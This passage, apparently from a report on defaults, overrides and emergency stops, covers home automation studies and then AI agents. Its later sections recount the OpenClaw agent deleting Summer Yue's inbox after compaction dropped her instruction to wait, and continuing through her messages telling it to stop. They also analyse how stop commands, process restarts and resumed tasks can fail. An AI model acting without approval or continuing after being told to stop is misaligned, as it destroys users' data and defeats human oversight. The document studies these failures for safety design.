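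People do better when there are few requests and they can understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant on a travel day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. This test was easier than Anthropic's because the descriptions were in plain language and gave the amount or recipient, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave people reason to stay alert. It was harder in one way, because some of the seven were actions a person might welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport, though nobody had asked it to.

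Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. That is reasonable when somebody will be there to answer, but in a headless program that treats "ask" as a refusal, the rules would block nearly everything they cover, including actions the person wanted, such as booking the taxi.

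### A change of default in Canadian homes

The clearest comparison between the two meanings of silence outside the laboratory involves household electricity. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a 17-month experiment with a large Canadian utility. A few times a month, households could earn between one and six Canadian dollars for using less power during a three-hour "peak event". The researchers randomised the timing separately for each household, and an app announced every event 21 hours ahead and again two hours ahead.

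In the first of three programmes, 242 households had to reduce their consumption by hand. In the second, 184 households also had controllers on their thermostats, water heaters or car chargers, and could switch these off from a phone. The third gave 177 households the same equipment, but the utility reduced their consumption automatically unless they opted out in the app.

The automated households used 26.3% less electricity during events. Households with the phone controls but no automation used 4.8% less, and those with neither used 5.3% less, so the equipment alone made no measurable difference. Changing what happened when people did nothing made the reduction about five times as large. Roughly doubling the reward for the largest cuts had no detectable effect in any of the programmes.

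The researchers assigned the invitations at random, but households could decline, and 42% accepted the automated programme and 59% the manual one. Some people who would have objected had probably already declined. The random timing of events helps with this problem because the researchers could compare each household with itself on other days. The results held when they did this within each programme separately.

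People in the automated programme opted out only 4% of the time, counting each device in each event separately. About 90% of these opt-outs were overrides, made by adjusting a thermostat during the event. At most 0.4% of cases could therefore have been vetoes made during the 21 hours of warning beforehand. People seem to have responded much more to a cold room than to the advance warning.

The households' silence could still have meant agreement. Automated households cut their use by 24.6% on days when they opened the app, slightly more than the 21.8% on days when they didn't. If those who were paying attention had resented the events, they should have cut their use less on the days they opened the app. These households had also signed up, and the utility was paying them to accept mild events that ended after three hours. The experiment is strong evidence that the default decides most of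 the outcome for small acts of this kind. It doesn't show how many people would object in time to something they hadn't agreed to and couldn't feel.

### A heater, a door lock and a payment

Designers can choose the default by comparing the average loss from each option when nobody answers a proposal. Let *p* be the share of unanswered proposals that are bad, *H* the harm from a bad act and *B* the benefit lost when a good act doesn't happen. Failing open (acting without an answer) causes an average loss of *pH* per proposal, and failing closed (not acting) causes an average loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Failing open is better only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

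The default for unanswered requests has to be set for each action, because the same heater needs to fail closed for some actions and open for others. If nobody answers a request to lower the temperature in a house that seems empty, failing closed wastes a little gas, while failing open saves it but may chill somebody the sensor missed. For most homes both losses are small, and the Canadian results show how much of the saving disappears if people have to approve each reduction. For a household with a newborn or someone who is ill, *H* is much larger, so the software should lower the temperature only if someone approves. When the pipes are close to freezing, turning the boiler on by mistake wastes some gas, but waiting for an answer that never comes can flood the house, so the boiler should start without approval.

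Door locks also need different defaults for different actions. If the system proposes to unlock the door for a courier, the door should stay locked unless someone approves, because letting in a burglar would be worse than missing a parcel. A short veto window would be a poor safeguard here, since a five-minute window caught 8% of mistakes in the illustration. It is more reasonable for the system to lock the door at night without a reply, provided that someone who has stepped outside can get back in. In a fire, the door has to open from the inside at once, which leaves no time for an approval request or a veto window.

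Whether a payment should fail open, meaning it goes through if the owner doesn't respond, depends largely on whether the money can be recovered. Suppose a missed bill incurs a $25 late fee and a wrong payment loses an unrecoverable $500. Failing open is then better only if fewer than about one in 21 unanswered payments is wrong. If the bank will reverse a wrong payment and the only harm is $20 worth of phone calls, failing open is better as long as fewer than about 56% are wrong. These figures assume that errors are no more common when the owner is silent. Fraud breaks that assumption, because a thief who knows about the veto window can send a false invoice at 3 a.m., when the owner is unlikely to respond.

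Small payments that look harmless are a harder case, since people disagree about them. In Yan's study, 11 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved a $25 airport lounge pass they hadn't requested, and 23 refused. If the assistant had instead announced the purchase with a half-hour veto window, and people had noticed and responded at the rates in the earlier illustration, 60% of those who didn't want the pass would have cancelled in time. The other 40%, about 27 in every 100 people overall, would have paid for something they would have refused if asked.

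## Overriding by hand in homes and offices

Most opt-outs in the Canadian experiment were overrides. A person can override the automation without having read an announcement, as long as a control is within reach. But the automation may send the thermostat another setting a minute later. A rule inside the device, which few owners see, determines whether the person's choice lasts.

### Which setting wins

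A lock, lamp or heater can have only one setting at a time, but several programs may try to control it. In *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015) propose a way to resolve these conflicts. They call each program a *feature*. One feature might lock the front door at night, and another might unlock it when a resident presses a button. Each device has a *coordinator*, software that ranks the features' current requests by priority and applies the top one. If two requests have the same priority, the newer one ranks higher. A feature can withdraw its request by sending the value "dontCare", which lets a lower-priority feature control the device.

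The main example is a front door with an electronic lock. A request from the panel beside the door has the highest priority, followed by a feature that locks the door when sensors detect a possible intruder, one that unlocks it when a resident's car arrives, and one that keeps it locked at night. The panel outranks the intruder feature partly because intrusion sensors raise many false alarms. People also know more about a real emergency than the sensors can detect, and may need to let in a resident whom the intruder is chasing.

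A panel request lasts one minute. At night, somebody can unlock the door and walk through, and the night feature locks it again when the minute is up. During the day there is usually no other request on the list, in which case the coordinator leaves the lock as it is, and a door unlocked at noon can stay unlocked all afternoon.

Zave and colleagues tested whether people could follow these rules. Twenty employees of a large American company read a 350-word manual and worked out whether the door would be locked in 20 situations. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They easily understood that unlocking lasted a fixed time. It was harder to work out what happened afterwards, when the lock might switch to the opposite state, return to its previous one, go to a default or stay as it was.

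Manual control doesn't always have the highest priority. In the paper's heating example, a "vacation mode" outranks the thermostat dial, so a house-sitter who turns the dial while the owners are away gets no extra heat. A utility's setting can also outrank the household's, as when customers in Colorado couldn't change their own thermostats (a later section covers that case).

An overruled request can be dangerous if it takes effect later. Suppose a resident's car arrives home and triggers a request to unlock the front door. At the same moment a squirrel sets off the intruder sensors, and the intruder feature, which has higher priority, keeps the door locked. The resident walks round to the back, finds the squirrel and goes in that way. The intruder feature then withdraws its request, but the request to unlock is still on the list, so the front door opens with nobody there. To prevent this,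 Zave and colleagues want any feature that handles manual requests to cancel a request as soon as another feature overrules it.

Their heating example seems to break this rule because its manual feature always has a request on the list. If the house-sitter turned the dial to 25 degrees, that setting could take effect days later, when vacation mode ends.

A person can also bypass the software, for example by unlocking the door with an ordinary key. At night, the door could then stay unlocked until morning, because the coordinator has already sent the command "locked" and has no new command to send. The paper solves this with a program that compares the commands sent to the lock with the lock's actual position. If the position changes without a command, the program assumes somebody used a key. Another feature then requests the position set with the key for one minute, after which the night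 feature can lock the door.

### How long an override lasts

An override commonly lasts until the next scheduled change, for a fixed time, or until somebody cancels it. On a thermostat that lowers the heat at 10 p.m., an override that ends with the next scheduled change lasts five minutes if someone makes it at 9:55 and all night if they make it at 10:05. A fixed time is more predictable, but the designer has to guess how long the person's reason will last. An override with no set end can stay in place after the reason for it has passed, as when Californian households in Anderson and colleagues' study left settings in place for almost two weeks after the last Flex Alert.

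A lamp with a motion sensor in a child's bedroom shows how much the rule matters. When the sensor detects movement, its feature requests "on", and it withdraws the request after ten minutes without movement. If there are no other requests, the lamp is off. At 8:00 p.m. a parent carries in a sleeping child and the lamp comes on. The parent switches it off at the wall at 8:01 and leaves a minute later, and at 8:25 the child rolls over.

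| Rule for the wall switch | 8:01, parent switches the lamp off | 8:25, child rolls over | Next evening, parent comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor has priority | Stays on until 8:12 | Comes on | Comes on |
| Equal priority, newest request wins | Goes off | Comes on | Comes on |
| Switch has priority for 30 minutes | Goes off | Stays off, but comes on at 8:31 | Comes on |
| Switch has priority until 7 a.m. | Goes off | Stays off | Comes on |
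| Switch has priority until somebody cancels it | Goes off | Stays off | Stays off |

The 30-minute rule gives the strangest result, because the lamp turns on when nothing has moved for six minutes. At 8:25 the sensor's feature requests "on", and the coordinator keeps this on its list below the parent's "off". The parent's request expires at 8:31 but the sensor's lasts until 8:35, so the lamp turns on at 8:31. Cancelling overruled requests would fix this too, if the designer applied that rule to the sensor as well as to people.

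Only the 7 a.m. rule does what the parent wanted on both evenings, and it works because the child's night ends at a predictable time. After a lunchtime nap, the same rule would keep the lamp from coming on automatically for the rest of the day.

Another solution is to give the automation less to do. *Lightswitch-2002* (Reinhart, 2004) simulated lighting in a Toronto office, including a sensor that can switch lights off after people leave but can't switch them on. The sensor therefore can't override somebody who wants the light to stay off, and in the simulation it still saved an average of 20% of the electricity for lighting. But people have to turn the lights on themselves, so in the bedroom, the parent would have to find the switch while carrying the child.

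### How often people override thermostats

The largest set of figures comes from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), which used data from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average demand-response event began at around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. The rate depended especially on how often people normally changed their settings, their previous experience of such events, the outdoor temperature and the length of the event.

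Many homes are empty at 3 p.m. on a weekday, with no one there to object, so this doesn't mean that 87% of households were content. If half the homes had been empty, the rate among occupied homes would have been about 26%.

The override rate per event also differs from the share of households that ever override. If each household had an independent 12.9% chance of overriding each event, about three quarters would override at least once in ten events. But some households override much more than others. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 American households, found that past overrides were an important predictor of later ones. A low average rate can therefore include a small group of people for whom the system is wrong almost every time.

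*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022) studied 403 thermostats in a Southern California Edison programme, also in 2019. In each event, roughly 15% of participants used an override to leave. The share was similar for short and long events, whereas the larger study found that length mattered.

The two studies also differ on how much of the power reduction is lost to overrides. In the larger one, the share of the expected reduction lost was of the same order as the override rate. The Californian study, which used a model to predict each home's cooling load, found that overrides halved the savings. The loss grew as an event went on, and in the last hour overrides pushed electricity use for cooling above what it would have been with no event. This is probably because a house that has been warming up for hours needs extra cooling to return to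 its usual temperature, so one override can cancel the savings from several other homes.

The Californian study also estimated the programme's *effective load carrying capability*, a measure of how much a resource helps keep the power supply reliable. Overrides reduced it by about a quarter, from 34% to 25%. Utilities therefore have a financial reason to make overriding harder, but they could also plan for a realistic number of overrides.

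Both override rates are well above the 4% opt-out rate in the Canadian experiment. But that figure includes water heaters and car chargers, and people are less likely to notice when these pause than when a room gets hot.

### The 88% figure for blinds

Researchers often cite a much higher override rate for automatic blinds. For example, *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) mentions overrides "as high as 88 %". Its source is *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds* (Reinhart and Voss, 2003), a study of ten German offices from March to December 2000.

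*Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019) reports that when an automatic system lowered the blinds to keep out the sun, people raised them again 88% of the time. Reinhart and Voss found that people were more willing to accept automatic opening than automatic lowering.

The system adjusted the blinds 3,012 times, counting movements in both directions, and people corrected 1,413 of those adjustments (47%) within 15 minutes. That is still a high rate, and including later corrections would raise it.

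Much of the disagreement may have come from a poorly chosen threshold. To prevent overheating, the system lowered the blinds when the light on the front of the building exceeded 28,000 lux. The occupants used their blinds to block direct sunlight and incoming light above about 50,000 lux, so on many bright days the system probably lowered blinds that people would have left up. With a different threshold, the same people might have overridden the system far less often. A later section covers whether a system can learn that threshold from their corrections.

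### Overriding once and giving up on the automation

A person who raises a blind objects to one movement, and the system can move the blind again later, which in the German offices could happen after two hours. Someone who switches off the automatic mode also refuses all future movements. This may be reasonable, but it also prevents movements that the person would have liked.

In *Building automation and perceived control*, Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014) observed both kinds of objection over five months in 40 Dutch offices with motorised outside blinds. People could move the blinds by hand or take them out of automatic mode. The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, an average of 0.86 per office per day, and users started 73.6% of them. Automatic mode was off in most of the offices.

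The 73.6% is the share of all adjustments that people made, including those in offices with no automation left to override, so it is not an override rate. Once somebody switches the automatic mode off, they make no more overrides, so a building manager who counted only overrides might conclude that people had got used to the system when they had actually stopped using it.

In *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues (2014) report that most occupants permanently switched off the blinds' automatic mode. They then simulated how each pattern of use would affect heating and cooling. Average daily consumption was 871 for people who kept the automatic mode and 2,573 for those who moved the blinds themselves. The paper gives both figures in watts per day, which isn't a unit of energy, so the ratio of about one to three is more informative than the amounts.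 The ratio comes from a simulation of one building, but it shows how much more energy people could use by abandoning the automatic mode than by occasionally overriding it.

It is better to give people less reason to turn off automated blinds than to make the off switch hard to find, which would reduce recorded abandonment but leave people stuck with blinds they dislike. Luna-Navarro and colleagues tested one design in an open-plan office in northern Italy in the autumn of 2020. For 17 days the blinds moved automatically, but anyone could override them from a touchscreen, which paused the automation for 30 minutes. People then had only manual control for 17 days, after which the automation returned for another 17.

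The 11 volunteers were generally more satisfied with automation they could override than with manual control alone, and this included their satisfaction with their personal control over the room. One reason may be that the automatic blinds closed before the sun became a problem, while people with manual control tended to wait until the glare bothered them. At the desks nearest the windows, the temperature was above 27°C for 73 hours during the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the two automatic periods.

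With the automation, the volunteers still wanted more daylight and a better view, and they disliked the system's 15-minute wait before moving the blinds. The study was small, and the weather changed between periods. It also measured satisfaction over a few weeks, so it doesn't establish whether people would keep the automation on for years.

People also seem to correct automatic blinds less when they can tell what the blinds are about to do. *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (2016) reports two experiments with automatic blinds on a virtual window. With an interface that showed the system's status and intentions, users made fewer corrections after automatic movements, followed the system's suggestions more often and were more satisfied. A virtual window is a weak test because users don't have to live with it for a whole summer.

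De la Barra Luegmayer's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façade* (2026), reaches similar conclusions from literature reviews, laboratory experiments and surveys. Disruptive automation led to more overrides, and people more readily accepted systems they could understand, predict and easily control. They generally preferred a mix of manual and automatic control, and how much automation they wanted varied with the time of day and what the system controlled.

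In one of the experiments, 20 people tried different controls for lights and blinds. Ease of reach was the strongest predictor of their overall satisfaction, ahead of ease of use. They expected to prefer simple analogue controls, but after trying the controls they leaned towards digital ones that gave more information. Reinhart likewise notes that office workers are less likely to interrupt their work to use a switch by the door than one within reach of their desk. Override rates therefore depend partly on how far people have to walk, and moving a switch closer can raise the rate while making the automation more acceptable.

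### A wave that could silence a smoke alarm

Designers can let people object with a gesture so that they do not have to reach a control. The Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from Nest Labs, had a feature called Nest Wave that let people temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the alarm. This is useful when burnt toast sets off an alarm on the ceiling.

The alarm could register other movements as a wave. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near the alarm during a fire could prevent it from sounding immediately. The feature was on by default. The recall in May 2014 covered about 440,000 alarms, although Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

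A system that has to recognise objections from people's behaviour can make two kinds of error. In a *missed objection*, somebody waves at a smoke alarm to silence it after burning toast, and it keeps sounding. In an *imagined objection*, somebody is hurrying children out of a burning house, and the alarm registers the movement as a request for silence. A screen reduces both errors because it can show people what the system has registered and let them correct it. Without one, people may not realise they have silenced something.

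An alarm that is less sensitive to movement mistakes fewer ordinary movements for objections but misses more real ones. In a made-up example, suppose 1,000 alarms go off, 990 because of cooking and 10 because of fire. Somebody waves in objection to every cooking alarm, and nobody deliberately waves during a fire. A sensitive detector recognises 90% of the waves and mistakes ordinary movement for a wave in 20% of the fires, so it misses 99 objections and delays the alarm in two fires. A stricter detector recognises 60% of the waves and makes that mistake in 2% of the fires, so it misses 396 objections but delays the alarm in only 0.2 fires on average. The stricter design therefore annoys about 165 more people for each delayed fire alarm it prevents, which most people would consider a good trade.

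The sensible balance is different for a motion-sensing lamp, because wrongly detecting an objection only leaves somebody briefly in the dark. Gestures are also an unusually bad way to silence smoke alarms. People in a fire move quickly and wave their arms at smoke, so false signals are most likely when silencing the alarm is most dangerous.

Similar errors can occur without a gesture. The door-lock program described by Zave and colleagues infers that somebody has used a key when the lock's position changes without a command, and it assumes that the lock responds to commands quickly and reliably. If a stiff lock responded late, the program could mistake the movement for a person's action and hold the door in the wrong position for a minute. A thermostat makes the opposite error of missing a person's action. When somebody opens a window because the room is too hot, it detects only that the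 air is getting colder and turns the heating up.

Nest released a software update that disabled the wave feature. This stopped ordinary movement from overriding the alarm, but it also meant people could no longer override it by waving. The update installed automatically on alarms that were connected to the internet and linked to a Nest account. Other owners had to connect and link their alarms first, so an alarm whose owner never heard about the recall could still register ordinary movement as a wave.

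## Stopping a system that is already running

An override changes one result at a time, so it is little use against a program that acts faster than a person can correct it. In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the email inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Yue's copy was running on a Mac mini, a desktop computer.

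### Three minutes of messages

Yue described the incident in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had told the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that OpenClaw compacted the conversation, shortening the earlier part to fit the amount of text the model can work with at once. This removed her instruction to wait.

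At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

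An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, while IBTimes UK puts it in the thousands.

The AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue* describes an agent that tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The model may have read the commands and disobeyed them, as this description suggests, but the software may never have treated Yue's messages as commands, or the model may not have read them in time. The agent later admitted that it had violated her instruction, but that doesn't settle which happened, because a model can write such an apology from the record of the conversation in any of these cases.

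### Messages that the model has to read

OpenClaw's *gateway* is an ordinary program that receives chat messages, passes them to a language model and runs the commands the model writes. An ordinary message stops the work only if the chat service delivers it, the gateway passes it on, and the model reads it, interprets it as an order to stop, and follows it.

A message telling an AI system to stop can take a long time to reach the model. According to OpenClaw's *Queue steering*, a new message doesn't interrupt a command that is already running. In the default mode, called *steer*, the gateway holds the message until the current batch of commands has finished and then passes it to the model. If one of those commands loops through a whole inbox, the model can't receive the word "stop" until the loop ends.

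In two other modes, *followup* and *collect*, messages wait until the task is over, so the system would receive an order to stop deleting only after it had finished deleting. A fourth mode, *interrupt*, ends the task whenever a new message arrives. This is safer in an emergency, but it also ends the task when someone only wants to add an instruction such as "keep anything from my landlord".

Yue's agent issued several commands while she was typing, so if it was in steer mode, the model probably had a chance to read at least one of her messages. In followup or collect mode, it had no chance to read any of them. Yue doesn't mention the mode in her posts, and the default may have been different at the time.

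Messages can also be lost in compaction. The instruction "Wait for my approval" was lost this way because it existed only as text in the conversation, and a later compaction could remove "stop" too.

### Commands that the gateway handles

OpenClaw also had a faster stop that worked from a phone. @gguf/claw's *Slash Commands*, a repackaged copy of that month's documentation, explains that the gateway handles certain commands immediately, without queueing them or sending them to the model.

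The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that before the change, the gateway accepted only "/stop" or one of six words as a command to stop: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message. "Stop" would have worked, but none of Yue's four messages, including "STOP OPENCLAW", matched. If she was running a version from about that time, the gateway treated them all as ordinary conversation.

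Exact matching prevents the gateway from ending a task whenever a message contains the word "stop", as in "Stop the newsletter from my gym". The developers therefore kept exact matching and made the list of stop phrases longer. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, in OpenClaw (2026), include "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message that now works as a stop command, along with stop words in several other languages.

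"Do not do that" was harder to classify because a person might say it about a single action. The first version of the change still treated it as conversation, but the released version made it a stop command. Three of Yue's four messages would work as stop commands today, and the fourth was a question.

No list of stop phrases can cover everything a frightened person might type. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* doesn't include "leave my email alone". It also leaves out "wait", which the gateway used to accept. OpenClaw's web interface has a stop button, which avoids the problem of wording. OpenClaw calls its typed stop "out-of-band" because the model doesn't have to read it, but both the typed stop and the button need the gateway to be working.

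A stop command also doesn't end everything the agent may have started. "/stop" ends the current task in one chat session, clears the messages waiting there and stops any sub-agents, which are helpers the main agent started for parts of the job. If the agent left a program running in the background, OpenClaw's guidance is to ask the agent to end it, so users depend on the model again.

Scheduled jobs have separate task records, and OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* lists their default notification setting as "silent". Somebody who stops a chat session may therefore not know that another job is running or will start later. Shutting down the gateway itself requires a separate command, and All Things How reports that people often confuse this with stopping a session.

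Stop commands in other software can also behave unexpectedly. GitHub's *Cancel and roll back* describes a coding tool in which pressing Ctrl+C cancels the current operation at once if no other prompts are waiting. If three are waiting, the first three presses remove those, and only the fourth cancels the operation. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes motor-control software whose stop command skips the queue but can't interrupt a move to a set position, so the motor finishes the move.

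### Ending the process or removing access

When Yue ended the processes on the Mac mini, she needed nothing from the model or the gateway. Cutting the computer's power would also have worked. These are out-of-band stops in the full sense, and they take effect at once when somebody is at the machine. (Whether a capable model might work against such a stop is a question for a later section.)

A stopped program may start again. Background programs often have a supervisor, software that restarts them after a crash, and it can treat a deliberate stop as a crash. *How to Properly Close Clawdbot Daemon*, by kentchun33333, describes this happening on a Mac with Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw. When the owner killed the process, macOS immediately restarted it. To keep it off, the owner had to tell macOS to unload the service.

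According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, the gateway stops by default when the current Mac app closes, but an owner can set it to keep running in the background after the app closes. When the app itself runs the gateway, it restarts the gateway 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds after successive crashes and stops trying after the fifth rapid failure. If the app treated a person's intervention as a crash, that person might have to end the process five times.

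Interrupted work can also return. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* explains that scheduled jobs and unsent messages stay on disk, and that the gateway automatically resumes eligible tasks after a restart. The gateway gives the agent a note to inspect the current state and continue. It also resumes interrupted sub-agents, although OpenClaw limits recovery for any that repeatedly need it.

All this is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop the agent could go back to deleting emails when somebody turns the computer on to see what is left. The documentation covers current versions, so Yue's copy may have behaved differently.

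Switching a computer off doesn't necessarily cancel scheduled work either. A second post by Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that Cowork, its general-purpose agent, skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep at the set time and runs it automatically when the computer wakes. A stop lasts only if the software records that a person wanted the system off. OpenClaw's Mac app does this when somebody pauses the gateway, which stays paused even after an update.

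An owner can also block an agent's actions by revoking its credentials. If Yue had revoked OpenClaw's access at her email provider, the agent could have kept running, but the provider would have refused its commands. An owner can do this from a phone, even if the agent runs in another country. However, the owner needs to know every account the agent can use, and some services accept existing credentials until they expire. Disconnecting the agent's computer from the network is simpler, but the agent can still delete files on that computer.

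None of these methods of stopping a system cancels an action that another service has already accepted. If an agent asks an email provider to delete 500 messages in a single request, the provider may finish deleting them after the agent's computer is off.

Some ways of stopping a system also take longer to work than others. Suppose an agent deletes 100 emails a minute and its owner notices after two minutes. These figures and the other times in the table are invented.

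| Way of stopping the agent | Delay after noticing | Emails deleted in total |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a command that the gateway handles | 10 seconds | 217 |
| Running to the computer and ending the process | 1 minute | 300 |
| Typing a message that the model reads after a three-minute batch of commands | 3 minutes 10 seconds | 517 |
| Typing a message that waits until the task is over | The rest of the task | Everything the agent set out to delete |

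The agent deletes 200 of these emails before the owner notices anything, and no stop that the owner has to trigger can prevent that.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

Stopping abruptly was the right choice for Yue's inbox because it left some of the messages in place. It also works for a lamp, unless someone on the stairs needs the light. Other systems can do more damage if someone stops them partway through a task, so they need a way to reach a safe state first.

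Suppose a program is moving 100,000 orders from a shop's old database to a new one, and somebody cuts the power after 60,000. If the program made all the changes as a single transaction, the database discards the unfinished work when it restarts, and the old records remain intact. But large migrations often run in batches, so the shop could be left with 60,000 orders in the new database and 40,000 in the old one. It would be better to let the program finish its current batch and record how far it got before stopping. GitHub's tool does something similar with files. It completes any write in progress, to avoid leaving a corrupted file, and abandons the remaining changes.

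A wheeled robot on a level floor usually comes to rest when it loses power. A two-legged robot may fall over, and an arm without brakes may drop whatever it is holding, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. These robots need to reach a stable position before the power goes off.

Stopping an AI system that controls heating during a frost should halt only the software that chooses the temperature and leave a simple frost thermostat in control of the boiler. The software's last setting will still be in place after the stop. If it has already lowered the target to 17 degrees while somebody is ill upstairs, the bedroom will stay cold until a person turns the dial.

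Whether to stop a system at once or wait for a safe point depends on which would cause more harm. Let *r* be the harm per minute if the system continues, *t* the number of minutes until it can stop safely, and *C* the harm from an abrupt stop. Stopping at once is better when *rt* is greater than *C*. In Yue's case, *r* was high and *C* was close to zero. When a migration is going well, *r* is close to zero, but an abrupt stop may require a day of repairs.

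The hard case is a migration that is corrupting the orders, because both numbers are then large. Smaller batches help by reducing *t*. A system can also try a gentle stop first and a forced one if that fails. When somebody quits OpenClaw's Mac app, the app gives the gateway time to shut down, then forces it to exit if it doesn't respond.

### Who can reach the button

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya argue that a simple and reliable way to turn a robot off is crucial. They say robots typically have a physical emergency button. Pepper, a humanoid robot, has it on its back, just below the neck, and TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, has it on its base. The researchers don't compare these positions or test how quickly people can reach them.

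Each position suits some people better than others. Someone facing Pepper has to reach around it, and someone in a wheelchair may have trouble getting behind it in a narrow hall. Someone who has fallen may be able to reach a button on the base, but someone with a bad back would have to bend down beside a moving machine. Someone lying in bed across the room can't reach either button.

Yue could stop the agent at the Mac mini because she was close enough to run to it. From a train, she would have needed a way to stop it remotely. When an agent runs in a company's data centre, its owner can't go to the machine to stop it.

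Cowork's scheduled tasks run only while the owner's computer is awake and the app is open. Willison calls this an important limitation and hopes Anthropic is working on a cloud version. Such a version would be more convenient, but closing the laptop would no longer halt anything. A remote stop would then be essential. (A later section covers laws that require a stop and the question of who may use it.)

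### Stop controls on 30 agents

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that can run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. At least the last three can start on an automatic trigger, so they may be running when nobody is watching.

An entry of "None found" in the index doesn't prove that a system has no way to be stopped. It means that the researchers found no public information about the feature, and they used "None" only when they confirmed that a feature doesn't exist. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments, so some mistakes may remain. MobileAgent and n8n also have open-source software, and anyone who runs it on their own computer can end the process even if the manual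 doesn't explain how. Still, an undocumented stop is hard to find in an emergency.

The figure of 20 may also make the situation look better than it is, because a documented stop may not work. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If a company has 40 agents and one is misfiling invoices, its manager can stop that one only by halting the 39 useful ones too. Many managers would hesitate, and the misfiling would continue while they did.

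In the index, ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions, and another six show summaries of their reasoning. Five have a "watch mode" in which people can follow critical actions live. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. Usage monitoring tracks how much people use an agent, so any of these 12 could still display its actions. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run.

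### Interrupting an agent depends on watching it

People who can watch an agent sometimes interrupt it. In Claude Code data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one prompt.) Experienced users also let the agent run without approving any actions themselves in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

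The interruption rates are per turn and the approval rates per session, so they aren't directly comparable. A later Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), puts a typical session at about four turns. If each turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, new users would interrupt about 19% of four-turn sessions and experienced users about 31%.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually changing the settings to what they had wanted from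 the start. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, roughly the point at which the rate passed 40%.

People usually interrupted Claude for routine reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The 9% therefore measures ordinary steering, and people probably prevented damage in a much smaller share of turns.

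Interrupting an agent requires a person who can see it working. That is easy for the median Claude Code turn, which lasted 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, but somebody still had to be there to answer.

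The data are of little use for understanding unattended agents. The approval figures cover interactive sessions, and Anthropic's later report on about 400,000 sessions also leaves out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees separate actions and can't reliably link them into sessions. An interruption rate of zero, like a low override rate, doesn't indicate whether an overnight job is working perfectly or deleting all the email in an inbox.

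An unattended agent therefore needs a stop that works before anyone notices a problem. OpenClaw already has one for crashes. According to its developers, some automatic services do not start the next time if three starts fail within five minutes. A similar rule could make an email agent stop after 50 deletions and wait for its owner. In the earlier illustration, the agent would have stopped after 30 seconds, having deleted 50 emails instead of at least 200. But an owner who wanted to delete 5,000 old newsletters would have to raise the limit beforehand, or the agent would stop after the first 50.

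## Undoing what the system has done

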